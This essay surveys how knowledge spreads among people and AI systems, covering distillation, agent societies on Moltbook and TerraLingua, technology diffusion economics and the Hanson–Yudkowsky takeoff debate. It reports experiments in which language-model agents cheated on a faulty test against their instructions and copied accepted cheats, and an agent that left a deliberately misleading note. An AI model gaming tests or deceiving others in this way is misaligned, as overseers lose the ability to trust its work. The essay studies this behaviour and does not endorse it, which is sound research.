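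People disagree about how much Chinese AI models have caught up by copying. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The length of the lag doesn't show whether a developer is copying, because one that works things out independently also catches up. Computing power alone doesn't explain the differences, since Amazon's model is further behind than Moonshot's even though Amazon doesn't face the same chip restrictions. Moonshot's advantage could come from distillation or from better engineering. We would learn more if the American companies managed to cut off access to their models' answers, because the lag should then grow markedly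 if Washington is right. Ideas and skills also travel in the other direction. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models.

### Whether groups of agents accumulate knowledge

Agents that work together can pass on what they learn by writing it down. This takes only the computing needed to write and read the text, and whoever runs the shared space can delete the text or block agents' access. Text conveys facts and instructions well but, as Vaid's notes showed, it can leave out much of what shaped the writer's behaviour.

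*TerraLingua* tests whether text that language-model agents leave for one another can accumulate as human culture does. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid and search for food. Each lives for at most 100 time steps but can have offspring, so a population can last for the full 3,000 steps of a run. Agents can leave text for others to read, move or rewrite. The researchers ran each version of the world five times and used other language models to judge how new each text was and which earlier texts it built on.

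In the standard version, where food was scarce, the longest chain of texts that built on earlier texts averaged 175 links. It averaged 102 when food was plentiful and agents had longer memories. In a version where agents could write texts but nobody could see them afterwards, the chains stayed short. However, most texts in every version contained nothing new. In the standard version, only about 0.4 percent reached even a medium score for novelty. On average, 41 percent of the agents in a text's own community read it, compared with 6 percent of those outside.

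The long chains are good evidence that agents reuse earlier work, but weaker evidence that they accumulate knowledge. Populations whose agents couldn't see one another's texts lasted longer, averaging 2,251 steps compared with 1,671. The researchers think this was because those agents had less to process. But if the texts had been as useful as the Netsilik's knowledge of seals, populations that couldn't read them should have died out sooner. Some texts were meant to mislead. One agent left a warning that food was sparse in the south to keep others out of its way.

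The agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million accounts, were a much larger group but did worse. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) secretly added their own agents to post three kinds of tasks and record how the others responded.

| Task | Posts | Posts with no outside comment | What the comments achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer to 0.19% of the questions |
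| School maths, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempted solutions were right |
| Posting the next number in a sequence | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments continued the sequence |

Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 percent of the exam questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 7 percent. According to Li and colleagues, these models were among the most capable and most widely used on the platform. Where discussions took place, they didn't help much. The researchers removed comments that gave the answer, then showed nine models the remaining comments on 35 questions. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse.

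The school maths results suggest that the main problem was attention. Agents that tried to combine facts from several comments nearly always succeeded, but very few tried. In Henrich's model of how an invention spreads, such a group has a reasonably high chance of learning from each contact but almost no contacts, so it is far below the threshold for spreading anything.

But agents on Moltbook had no reason to answer a stranger's exam question. People on a social network might ignore one too, and Li and colleagues didn't post the same tasks to a human network for comparison. The test shows that putting millions of capable agents in one place doesn't make them collaborate, but it didn't measure how well they would do in a team with a shared goal.

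Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, argue that the shape of the network limits the agents' collective intelligence. They analysed 2.36 million Moltbook posts from January to March 2026 and found that 93.5 percent received no replies. In the discussions that did form, a few popular agents attracted comments from others that didn't interact with one another. Moltbook scored 0.41 on a measure of how equally group members take part, compared with 0.69 for a face-to-face gathering of 403 people.

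The team also ran 1,040 simulations, using agents that followed fixed rules, to see how the form of interaction affects the spread of a norm. When the agents influenced one another in pairs, a norm that started with 5 percent of them reached more than 90 percent. When they followed the majority in groups of three, the same norm fell to under 2 percent, but one that started with 15 percent reached 97 percent, as happens in complex contagion.

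In a further experiment with 22 language models from ten companies, the measure of equal participation hardly differed between models under the same conditions. The researchers decided which agents could talk to which, so this measure was bound to come out much the same for every model. They didn't fix whether agents would adopt the norm, and the share that did ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a group is limited by how its members interact and not by how intelligent they are. The evidence from Moltbook itself has another weakness, since 66 percent of its active accounts showed at least one sign of being a puppet in a coordinated group.

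### How cheating spreads

Agents that read one another's work may copy it too readily. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied agents that left notes for one another on a public wiki and found that an agent's chance of choosing an option roughly equals that option's share of what the agent can see. If a fifth of the recent names contain "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers will put "Scout" in theirs.

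For choices between two ways of writing something, such as "confirmed" and "CONFIRMED", the model is

P(*A*) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ.

Here ρ is the share of form *A* in the text the agent can see. μ_A is the chance that an agent writes *A* when it sees only *B*, and μ_B is the chance that it writes *B* when it sees only *A*. Both reflect the agent's own habits. For choices such as capitals and number formats, they add up to 0.28 on average. If they are equal, an agent that sees only *A* will use it 86 percent of the time, and one that sees only *B* will still use *A* 14 percent of the time. For words that agents had coined on the wiki, μ_A and μ_B add up to only 0.09, so nearly every use is a copy.

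A similar model explains the agents' names. Each newcomer builds a name from three pieces, copying each piece from one of the last 30 names with 93 percent probability and otherwise inventing a new one. The model produces 252 different pieces, and the real names had 256. The researchers chose the 7 percent rate of invention partly to match that total, so the model's fit to the whole distribution, from the rarest pieces to the most common, is stronger evidence.

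The models fit the data even though they leave out quality. This doesn't show that agents ignore quality when it matters, because there is no right answer to how a name should look.

In 17 experiments on cheating, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and failed correct code. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade, or they could report the fault. With one OpenAI model, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

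Even when an AI reviewer checked the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. Vaid suggests that the word "accepted" may act as permission, and that the record also shows agents a method that works. Both probably contribute. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat without approval.

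Copying succeeded in Rendell's tournament because individuals performed the behaviours that had worked best for them. In Vaid's teams, however, the faulty test made cheating look like the best behaviour, so agents that copied what seemed to work learned to cheat.

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread by building 12 networks of 256 agents and planting one persistent cheater and 64 honest agents in each. Each of the other agents saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share was 12 percent after three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. No agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread also depended on the task.

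Whether an AI copied a teammate's cheat also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, so language models don't inevitably copy cheats. But when a team consists of copies of a model with this weakness, every member has it.

### Published research

A research paper carries less of a developer's know-how than any other channel, but it can reach everyone. It usually explains why a method works, which a file of weights doesn't, but it leaves out most of the failed attempts and small decisions behind the result, so readers have to rebuild the skill themselves. When Epoch AI tested models on inventing a training method, the newer ones already had information about the human method and still didn't get its full benefit.

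Reading a paper takes little effort, but reproducing a result in AI can require expensive experiments. In mathematics the paper may contain nearly everything a reader needs, which helps explain how Claude could adapt OpenAI's construction for the invariant subspace problem in nine days. Authors can prevent this kind of copying by keeping a method secret, as AI companies often do. Even distillation spreads through papers. Reuters learned how Chinese teams had used American models largely from papers those teams had published.

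### Why many copies may have few ideas

Exact copying can give an AI developer a huge population, but Henrich's model of skills also requires the members' results to vary. If one mind in a thousand has the right background to see the solution to some problem, a group of 1,000 different people has a 63 percent chance of including at least one such mind. A group of 1,000 copies of a single mind has only a 0.1 percent chance, because either all the copies can see the solution or none can.

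Real copies vary somewhat, because language models choose their words partly at random and agents may have different instructions or files. How much this helps depends on how similar their results remain. If results follow a bell curve and are unrelated, the best of 1,000 attempts will be far above the average. But if the correlation between any two copies' results is 0.5, the best of 1,000 copies will exceed their average only by as much as the best of about 55 independent workers would. At a correlation of 0.9, the equivalent number of independent workers falls to about four. The correlation must differ from task to task, and we have no good measurements of it for research.

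The wiki's agents could call themselves anything, but the 4,128 pieces in their names included only 256 different ones. In De Marzo and colleagues' model, this repetition comes mostly from imitation, which also produces fashions in baby names. Habits that persisted regardless of what an agent saw are better evidence of what the agents had in common from the start.

Giving copies different personalities may not help much. *TerraLingua* compared agents that had different levels of traits such as openness and dominance with agents that had no assigned traits. The agents' texts scored 0.68 for complexity both with and without the traits. Complexity of language is only a rough guide to variety of ideas, but the result suggests that telling a model to be adventurous doesn't give it knowledge it lacks.

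Developers could instead combine models with different training, or limit contact between groups of agents so that they don't all settle on the same approach. *TerraLingua* cites earlier work in which groups of language models innovated most when they were only partly connected, as Derex and Boyd had found with people. Copies have less need to differ when a job divides into separate pieces, such as testing each of the thousand struts of a bridge.

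## From research to use in the economy

Even if copies of an AI model produced many inventions, these would not raise people's incomes until businesses, hospitals and farms used them. Economists have some models of how research produces ideas and others of how firms and countries come to use existing ideas.

### Ideas that everyone can use

Modern theories of economic growth build on work that won Paul Romer a Nobel Prize in 2018. Romer emphasised that ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same idea at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of a company that wants to make a million workers more productive. It would have to buy a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Average income therefore depends on the total number of ideas, not the number per person.

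In Jones's model, research produces ideas and ideas raise productivity, *A*. Leaving units aside, the yearly growth rate of *A* is

*R*^λ / *A*^β.

*R* is the amount of research effort. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how much harder each further percent of productivity growth becomes as productivity rises. Growth stays steady only if the top of the fraction grows as fast as the bottom, which happens when *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *R*. So if β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers can't keep productivity growing by the same percentage every year.

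In the long run, the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population, so population growth ultimately limits economic growth. But that limit is a long way off. Jones attributes only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from more education, better use of people's talents and a rising share of the world's workers in research. None of these can rise forever, so Jones thinks growth could slow markedly unless countries find talented researchers they used to overlook or AI takes over some of the research.

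Growth in this model comes from finding new ideas, which seems to fit the generation view, but an idea is so valuable only because everyone can copy it. The model assumes that everyone does so immediately and without effort.

### Why growth takes more and more research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much research it takes to sustain growth. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology, or of the whole economy, divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number from research spending and the wages of highly educated workers.

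The best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort has grown by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while economic growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

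| What improved | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years to halve | β | Research needed for another percent after *A* doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 5.3% | 13 | 3.4 | 11 times as much |
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 10 | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| Corn yields | 6.2% | 11 | 4.5 | 23 times as much |
| Wheat yields | 3.3% | 21 | 3.7 | 13 times as much |

The last column follows from β if researchers don't duplicate one another's work (λ = 1). For corn and wheat, the table shows the lower of two estimates. Research productivity fell fast in chips, even though β is small there, because chips improved so much. Each doubling made the next only slightly harder, but there were more than 20 doublings.

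A comment on the study in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether ideas are getting "harder" to find, because going from one million transistors to two million is a much bigger step than going from one thousand to two thousand, and needing more people for it isn't surprising. This is a fair objection to the title, but it doesn't count against the finding, because living standards also grow by percentages.

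A more serious problem is that the figure for the whole economy reflects more than ideas, because it uses total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and equipment don't explain. An invention raises this only when people use it. If inventions had begun to spread more slowly, research productivity would appear to fall even if researchers were finding as many ideas as ever. Bloom and colleagues also mention that established firms may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position. The results for chip density and crop yield are more convincing because these measures are closer to what the researchers were trying to improve.

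If AI multiplied research effort by ten overnight, and effort then grew at its historical 4.3 percent a year, these estimates (with λ at 1 and β at 3.4) imply that productivity would be about 10 percent higher after one year than it would otherwise have been, and about 50 percent higher after ten. The gain would level off with productivity at just under twice what it would otherwise have been. In a field like chips, where β is 0.2, the eventual gain would be many thousandfold if nothing else limited it. Growth would stay faster only if research effort itself kept growing faster. The gains would be smaller if the new researchers were copies that tended to have the same ideas.

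### The gap between what people know and what they use

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, dropped the assumption that everyone uses new ideas immediately. They had noticed that well-educated American farmers took up new methods earlier than others. An educated farmer could read the technical journals and judge which ideas were promising, while a less educated one was prudent to wait until a neighbour had succeeded.

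In their model, *T* is the productivity a country would have if it used the best available techniques everywhere, and *A* is the productivity it actually has. Each year the country closes a share φ of the gap, so *A* rises by φ(*T* − *A*). Meanwhile the frontier, *T*, grows at rate *g*. If the country is far behind, it has a lot to adopt and grows faster than the frontier. As it catches up, it has less to adopt and its growth slows, until *A* and *T* grow at the same rate. At that point φ(*T* − *A*)/*A* equals *g*, which gives

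*A*/*T* = φ/(φ + *g*).

Suppose the frontier grows by 2 percent a year. A country that closes 2 percent of its gap each year will settle at half the frontier's level, about 35 years behind it. A country that closes 8 percent will settle at four fifths, about 11 years behind. Both will then grow by 2 percent a year. Faster spread therefore makes a country richer compared with the frontier, but long-run growth in all countries depends on the generation of new ideas.

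Reaching the long run can take many years, though. If the country at half the frontier raised φ from 2 to 8 percent, its growth would jump from 2 to 8 percent a year. After ten years it would have closed less than two thirds of the distance to its new level. An observer who saw only those ten years might conclude that the spread of innovations was the main source of growth, and would be right about that country and period.

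Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, found a weakness in this model. A country at a tenth of the frontier with φ at 8 percent would grow by 72 percent in a year, because it would have so much to adopt. But a country that far behind may lack the skills and equipment to use the newest techniques. They therefore considered a version in which the gain from adoption is φ(1 − *A*/*T*), which cannot exceed φ. The same country would then grow by 7.2 percent.

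The two versions differ little when the frontier moves slowly but greatly when it moves fast. The figures in the table are for a φ of 8 percent and a country that produces no inventions of its own.

| Growth of the frontier | Nelson and Phelps: final level | Version with a limit: final level |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 80% of the frontier | 75% of the frontier |
| 6% a year | 57% of the frontier | 25% of the frontier |
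| 20% a year | 29% of the frontier | Falls further behind forever |

If AI made the frontier grow by 20 percent a year, the economy in the first version would eventually grow by 20 percent a year too, even if adoption were slow. In the second version, the economy could never grow by more than 8 percent a year, however many inventions AI produced. The debate over whether slow adoption will hold back AI is partly about which of these equations is closer to the truth.

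The evidence from countries favours the version with a limit. Using data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind in productivity. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because the threshold comes from the same data. Schooling may also stand in for other things that poor countries lacked, such as stable government. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, so the limit may matter little in ordinary times, but that would change if the frontier suddenly moved ten times as fast.

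These models treat invention and adoption as things that happen to a country. In *Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation*, Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2021) let each firm choose whether to innovate, adopt another firm's technology or keep its own. Adoption uses up resources, so good and bad ways of making similar products exist side by side. Innovation widens the productivity gap between firms because the leaders pull away, while adoption narrows it.

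Letting firms choose also connects the two processes. If a firm can copy its rivals quickly and for free, it has less reason to do research, the same free-rider problem that Rogers's copiers create. But if the inventor can charge for a licence, wider adoption makes research more profitable. Making ideas easier to spread could therefore speed up or slow down the search for new ones, depending on whether inventors are paid when others adopt their ideas.

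### How much countries learn from one another

Eaton and Kortum (1994), in *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion*, estimated how many of the ideas a country uses come from abroad. They combined data on research and productivity in the five leading research economies with data on foreign patents, which inventors usually pay for only in countries where people are likely to use their ideas. They concluded that about half of American productivity growth came from foreign technology. Keller (2004), in *International Technology Diffusion*, puts the foreign share at 90 percent or more for most countries, because a handful of rich countries do most of the world's research.

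These figures are good evidence that no country could have become rich on its own inventions alone. They are weaker evidence on the main dispute, because every idea that is foreign to one country was invented in another, so the foreign share for the world as a whole is zero.

Keller also explains why ideas don't spread freely. Inventors may keep them secret or patent them, and much of the knowledge is tacit. Even when a multinational company wants to give a technology to its own subsidiary, the transfer can take a lot of work. In cases that the economist David Teece studied in 1977, transfer accounted for almost 20 percent of total project costs on average.

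*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) measured the delay directly for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. If a country used everything 45 years late while the frontier grew by 2 percent a year, its productivity would be about 41 percent of what it could have been. Newer technologies arrived sooner. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4 percent a year. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. If we treat 4 percent as a rough value for φ, a follower would settle at two thirds of the frontier.

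A technology can arrive in a country long before most people make much use of it. Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), studied arrival and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies. They found that arrival times have become more similar across countries, but that countries increasingly differ in how intensively they use the technologies. An update by the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, covers 31 technologies and finds that developing economies use them about half as intensively as advanced ones.

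Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can try a chatbot on the day it comes out. In earlier work, Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopt a technology faster if they already have the one that came before it, and most of the world already has phones and the internet. AI should therefore arrive much faster than electricity did. But we can't predict from past arrival times whether a hospital or a factory will then reorganise its work around AI.

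### What AI has done to the economy so far

In 2026 AI's effects on the economy were hard to see. The economics newsletter Noahpinion reported that most people used AI every day, but productivity growth was fairly strong rather than amazing, and employment had not changed much. There were slightly more long-distance truck drivers than a decade earlier. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cited studies that found only small productivity gains from language models up to 2025.

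It may be too early to see AI's effect on productivity. SiliconANGLE's *Measuring what matters* (2025), based on an interview with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, describes a "J-curve" in which companies invest heavily in a new technology long before they have measurable results. During that time they pay for equipment, training and experiments that don't yet produce anything to sell, so productivity can appear to fall. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because disappointing figures would look much the same if AI were less useful than its supporters believe.

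The Nelson and Phelps model can narrow down the possibilities. If AI had suddenly doubled the productivity that the best techniques allow, growth in an economy that had settled at its usual distance from the frontier would have jumped from 2 percent a year to more than 4 percent, however small φ was, because there would have been so much more to adopt. With φ at 8 percent, growth would have reached 12 percent. In the version with a limit, the jump would have been smaller, for example from 2 to 3 percent with φ at 4 percent. Growth has not jumped that much. So either AI has not yet come close to doubling the productivity that the best techniques allow, or something is limiting how quickly people can use it.

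Both could be true. Solving famous problems in mathematics adds little to what a shop or a hospital can do. When Epoch AI tested leading models on its own staff's work, they still fell short of an employee's standard. Some of the slow adoption may therefore reflect good judgement about what the models can do.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, is a tool whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it, not something like a separate species that will remake the world by itself. This view allows for large effects, since electricity and the internet both transformed society. In safety-critical uses, they find that adoption lags decades behind invention.

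In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this position after a year of rapid progress. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. They criticise both people who treat superintelligence as so powerful that it would overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

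The main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. If a drug took four years to discover and eight years to test, instant discovery by AI would still leave patients waiting eight years, only a third less than before.

However, long trials delay new drugs without necessarily limiting their number. If AI found ten times as many good drugs and hospitals could test them all at once, patients would start getting ten times as many after eight years. Trials would hold back progress permanently only if there were too few patients, doctors or laboratories to test more drugs. AI could also choose better candidates, so that fewer trials would fail. Kapoor and colleagues would probably agree with much of this, because they see finding a bottleneck as the start of the analysis. For example, they want to know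 whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators could work faster.

The argument is strongest where an organisation has to change many things at once before AI helps. It is weaker where one person can use AI without asking permission, as programmers and mathematicians often can. New companies built around AI from the start could also take customers from slow organisations, though they would still need permits, buildings and people's trust.

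### Broad automation or faster research

Many leaders of AI companies expect the greatest benefits to come through research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks about curing all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that AI's impact on scientific progress may "surpass everything else". *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, 2025) argues that most of the value will instead come from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy.

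American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute only 0.4 percentage points of this, about a fifth, to private and public research and development (R&D). About half came from capital deepening, meaning that workers had more equipment. Much of the rest came from things like better management, learning on the job and the spread of knowledge. They also estimate that a given percentage increase in labour raises output about five times as much as the same percentage increase in R&D.

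A fifth is probably too low for the contribution of new ideas. Businesses buy more equipment partly because research has made it worth buying. In a standard growth model with Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.6 for the effect of labour on output, a 1 percent rise in productivity eventually raises output per worker by about 1.7 percent. This would raise the share due to research to about 35 percent. Their estimate of a fifth also covers only American research, while Eaton and Kortum traced about half of American productivity growth to foreign technology. People who improve a process while they work also have new ideas, although nobody counts them as researchers.

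Another of their figures supports the opposite conclusion, at least while AI workers are scarce. They say that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. Suppose a country can add enough AI workers to increase its research workforce by 10 percent. If increasing all labour by 10 percent raises output by 6 percent, 10 percent more research would raise it by about 1.2 percent. The same AI workers would increase the general workforce by only 0.5 percent, raising output by 0.3 percent. On these figures, the first AI workers would be about four times as valuable in research. Once there were enough AI workers for every job, ordinary work would offer the larger total gain, because there is much more of it.

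Erdil and Barnett have two good replies. First, most of the benefit of research goes to people outside the company that pays for it, so companies may use AI for ordinary work even where research would do more for society. Second, an extra researcher adds little without the experiments, equipment and data that research also needs. They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves AI, and expect it to run short of computing power.

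They also expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. The mathematical results of 2026 count against the simplest version of this forecast, since AI transformed one kind of research while most ordinary jobs had hardly changed. But mathematicians don't need laboratories, so the forecast could still be right about medicine.

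### When more intelligence stops helping

Kording and Marinescu explain why even unlimited intelligence might have limited effects. They divide the economy into a physical part, which makes and moves things, and an intelligence part, which decides how to do this well. A restaurant, for example, needs both a cook and a recipe, and beyond a certain point a better recipe hardly improves the meal.

How soon the benefits level off depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Kording and Marinescu use an estimate from manufacturing, which Erdil and Barnett give as 0.7. If we give the two parts equal weight and keep the physical part fixed, multiplying intelligence by 10 multiplies output by about 2.4. Multiplying intelligence by 100 multiplies output by 3.7, and no increase in intelligence can multiply output by more than about five. There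 would be no ceiling if the elasticity were above 1.

The estimate is based on how factories replace workers with machines, so it may be a poor guide to how well intelligence can replace physical inputs. The calculation also holds the physical part of the economy fixed, although intelligence can be used to design better robots, factories and batteries. Noahpinion points out that people can build more robots and data centres by reinvesting what the economy produces, but can't quickly produce more people. The ceiling therefore describes the next few years better than the next fifty. Over the longer period, how fast people and machines can build the physical part matters more.

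AI might also help existing ideas spread. Noahpinion gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. Nobody can steal the method because nobody knows all of it; it consists of many small tricks that different employees use, not always noticing them. Noahpinion suggests that cameras and sensors could record such work in other factories, and that AI could use the recordings to suggest small experiments and keep the changes that work. Companies that are behind could then catch up much faster.

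This is still a conjecture. A recording shows what workers do with their hands but not everything they feel or decide, and a leading company would have little reason to share it with rivals. If the approach worked, AI could raise φ without producing any original ideas. In the Nelson and Phelps model, a country that raised the share of its gap closed each year from 2 to 8 percent would end up 60 percent richer than it would otherwise be.

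## What each view predicts about an AI takeoff

Slow adoption may delay AI's benefits to hospitals and factories, but an AI company can use its own inventions immediately. A takeoff would therefore probably begin with AI that improves AI. People who expect a takeoff disagree about whether a single project could get far ahead of all the others or its discoveries would soon spread to its rivals.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on leaks

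*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about AI takeoff in late 2008. ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.) Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which picks a set of tools useful for improving one another, improves them in secret, and reveals itself only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries.

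The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help them build better ones. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But Engelbart lost most of the team's funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that even a visit to the future would have helped them much, because building a good tool takes thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of people who build and use it.

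Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's computer mouse was nothing like a larger prefrontal cortex. He argued that Engelbart's inventions did too little to make his team better at inventing, whereas an improved brain helps with every later improvement. The human brain was Yudkowsky's main example of a runaway lead, since chimpanzees never caught up with us.

Hanson explained that lead by a barrier to copying. The important brain improvements that human ancestors happened on were genetic, and useful genes hardly ever cross between species, so the improvements could spread only as humans themselves spread. But people can imitate a technique or hear about it from others. Farming and industry gave the first groups to adopt them a much smaller advantage over everyone else, which Hanson attributed mainly to innovations leaking to other groups. The key question was therefore what would stop an AI's innovations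 from leaking too.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI would improve mainly by rewriting its own design. He thought AIs were unlikely to share such improvements, and even if they did, a person couldn't install a better algorithm in their own brain. Hanson still wanted to know why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon reach other AIs, and why an AI would fight people instead of trading with them. Yudkowsky's imaginary debate about the first brains offers a possible answer about trade, which is that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's help is worth.

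Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about two barriers to the spread of innovations, one between AIs and people and the other between AI projects. Yudkowsky was right about the first, since nobody can load a model's weights into a human brain, although people can use an AI's proofs and programs. Hanson was closer to the truth about the second, since the best model with public weights is only about three months behind the best closed one. Leaks between companies could prevent a local takeoff without stopping AIs as a group from leaving people behind.

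### Whether the human jump can happen again

People who accept Henrich's account of human origins can use it to argue against a sudden takeoff. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned disappeared when it died. Once human ancestors could pass on slightly more than they lost, knowledge began to build up, which was an enormous change. An AI that accumulates knowledge a little faster than people do would make a much smaller change, because it would join a process that is already under way. Even if it were brilliant and companies could copy it, it would add to the existing civilisation rather than start a new one.

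The AI researcher Quintin Pope makes a version of this argument, which Jan Kulveit quotes and criticises in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. On Pope's account, animals evolved to do billions of steps of learning, but the results were lost each time an animal died. Humans found a way around this flaw and advanced rapidly. Pope concludes that if AI development doesn't have the same flaw, human evolution gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

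Kulveit replies that animals pass things on in many ways besides genes, including teaching, hormones and beaver dams. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when a monkey does something with its hands and when it sees another do the same. If our ancestors could already copy one another, something other than the ability to copy must have triggered their success. Kulveit imagines a world in which anyone who exactly repeats a certain 128-bit string gains a 50 percent fitness advantage. A species might have more than enough memory for the string and lack only the string. If human culture began with a lucky find of that kind, AI could still make a similar jump.

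The neurons are weak evidence that monkeys can copy skills, since capuchins showed no sign of learning by observation in the laboratory tests that Boyd and Richerson describe. But Kulveit's main point doesn't depend on them. We can't use the cause of the first jump to rule out a second unless we know what that cause was. Not knowing the cause isn't evidence for a second jump either, and Kulveit is also sceptical of people who draw strong conclusions in favour of one.

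AI may have the flaw that Pope attributes to evolution. Kulveit points out that if you explain something new to GPT-4 and then open a new chat, the model no longer knows it. Agents still keep what they learn on the job only in their notes. If a company enabled its models to keep and combine what millions of copies learn, it would be taking something like the human step from losing knowledge to accumulating it. So the argument that this step happens only once works for humanity but may not work for AI.

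Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, responds differently to Henrich's model, in which people need to learn from others because large brains are a burden and lives are short. He argues that neither limit applies to AI in the same way. The computing needed to run a larger model grows only in proportion to its size, and the model need not age or die. In principle, it could keep learning alone for as long as its developers wanted. Shah still expects AIs to learn from others in practice, because this lets them use what people already know. Having many learners is also useful regardless of lifespan, because a thousand of them can try a thousand things at once.

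Being easy to copy helps AI on either view. If individual insight matters most, a developer can give one copy's discovery to all the others. If accumulation matters most, AIs can accumulate knowledge with smaller losses than people. Someone can therefore reject the idea that lone geniuses built civilisation and still expect AI to overtake people quickly.

If intelligence has a simple core, as Byrnes proposes, a takeoff could be sudden, because a small group that found the core might need little further work to reach superhuman ability. But existing AI systems are now strong enough to have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so a newcomer would have to outgrow them as well as the rest of the world.

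### Whether developers can overlook something as evolution did

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has an influential explanation of why humans pulled ahead so fast. Natural selection wasn't favouring chimpanzees that were good at science or at building up culture. When it began to favour such abilities, simple changes brought huge gains, because evolution had never selected for those abilities before. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

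In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo finds this argument plausible but far from convincing. One objection is that culture may become useful suddenly even if selection favours it all along. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill passes through 10 people on average before somebody gets it wrong. At 95 percent, it passes through 20. A small improvement in copying therefore doubles how long a skill lasts. AI could have a similar threshold. An agent that makes mistakes in 5 percent of its steps can go twice as far before its first mistake as one that makes them in 10 percent.

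Developers may also overlook something simple. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, which the field of AI dismissed for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers decide only the broad design of a modern network, and a training algorithm fills in the rest, so they may not notice what is missing. Because computing power keeps growing, an insight that would have brought a modest gain ten years ago might bring a much larger one if somebody finds it now.

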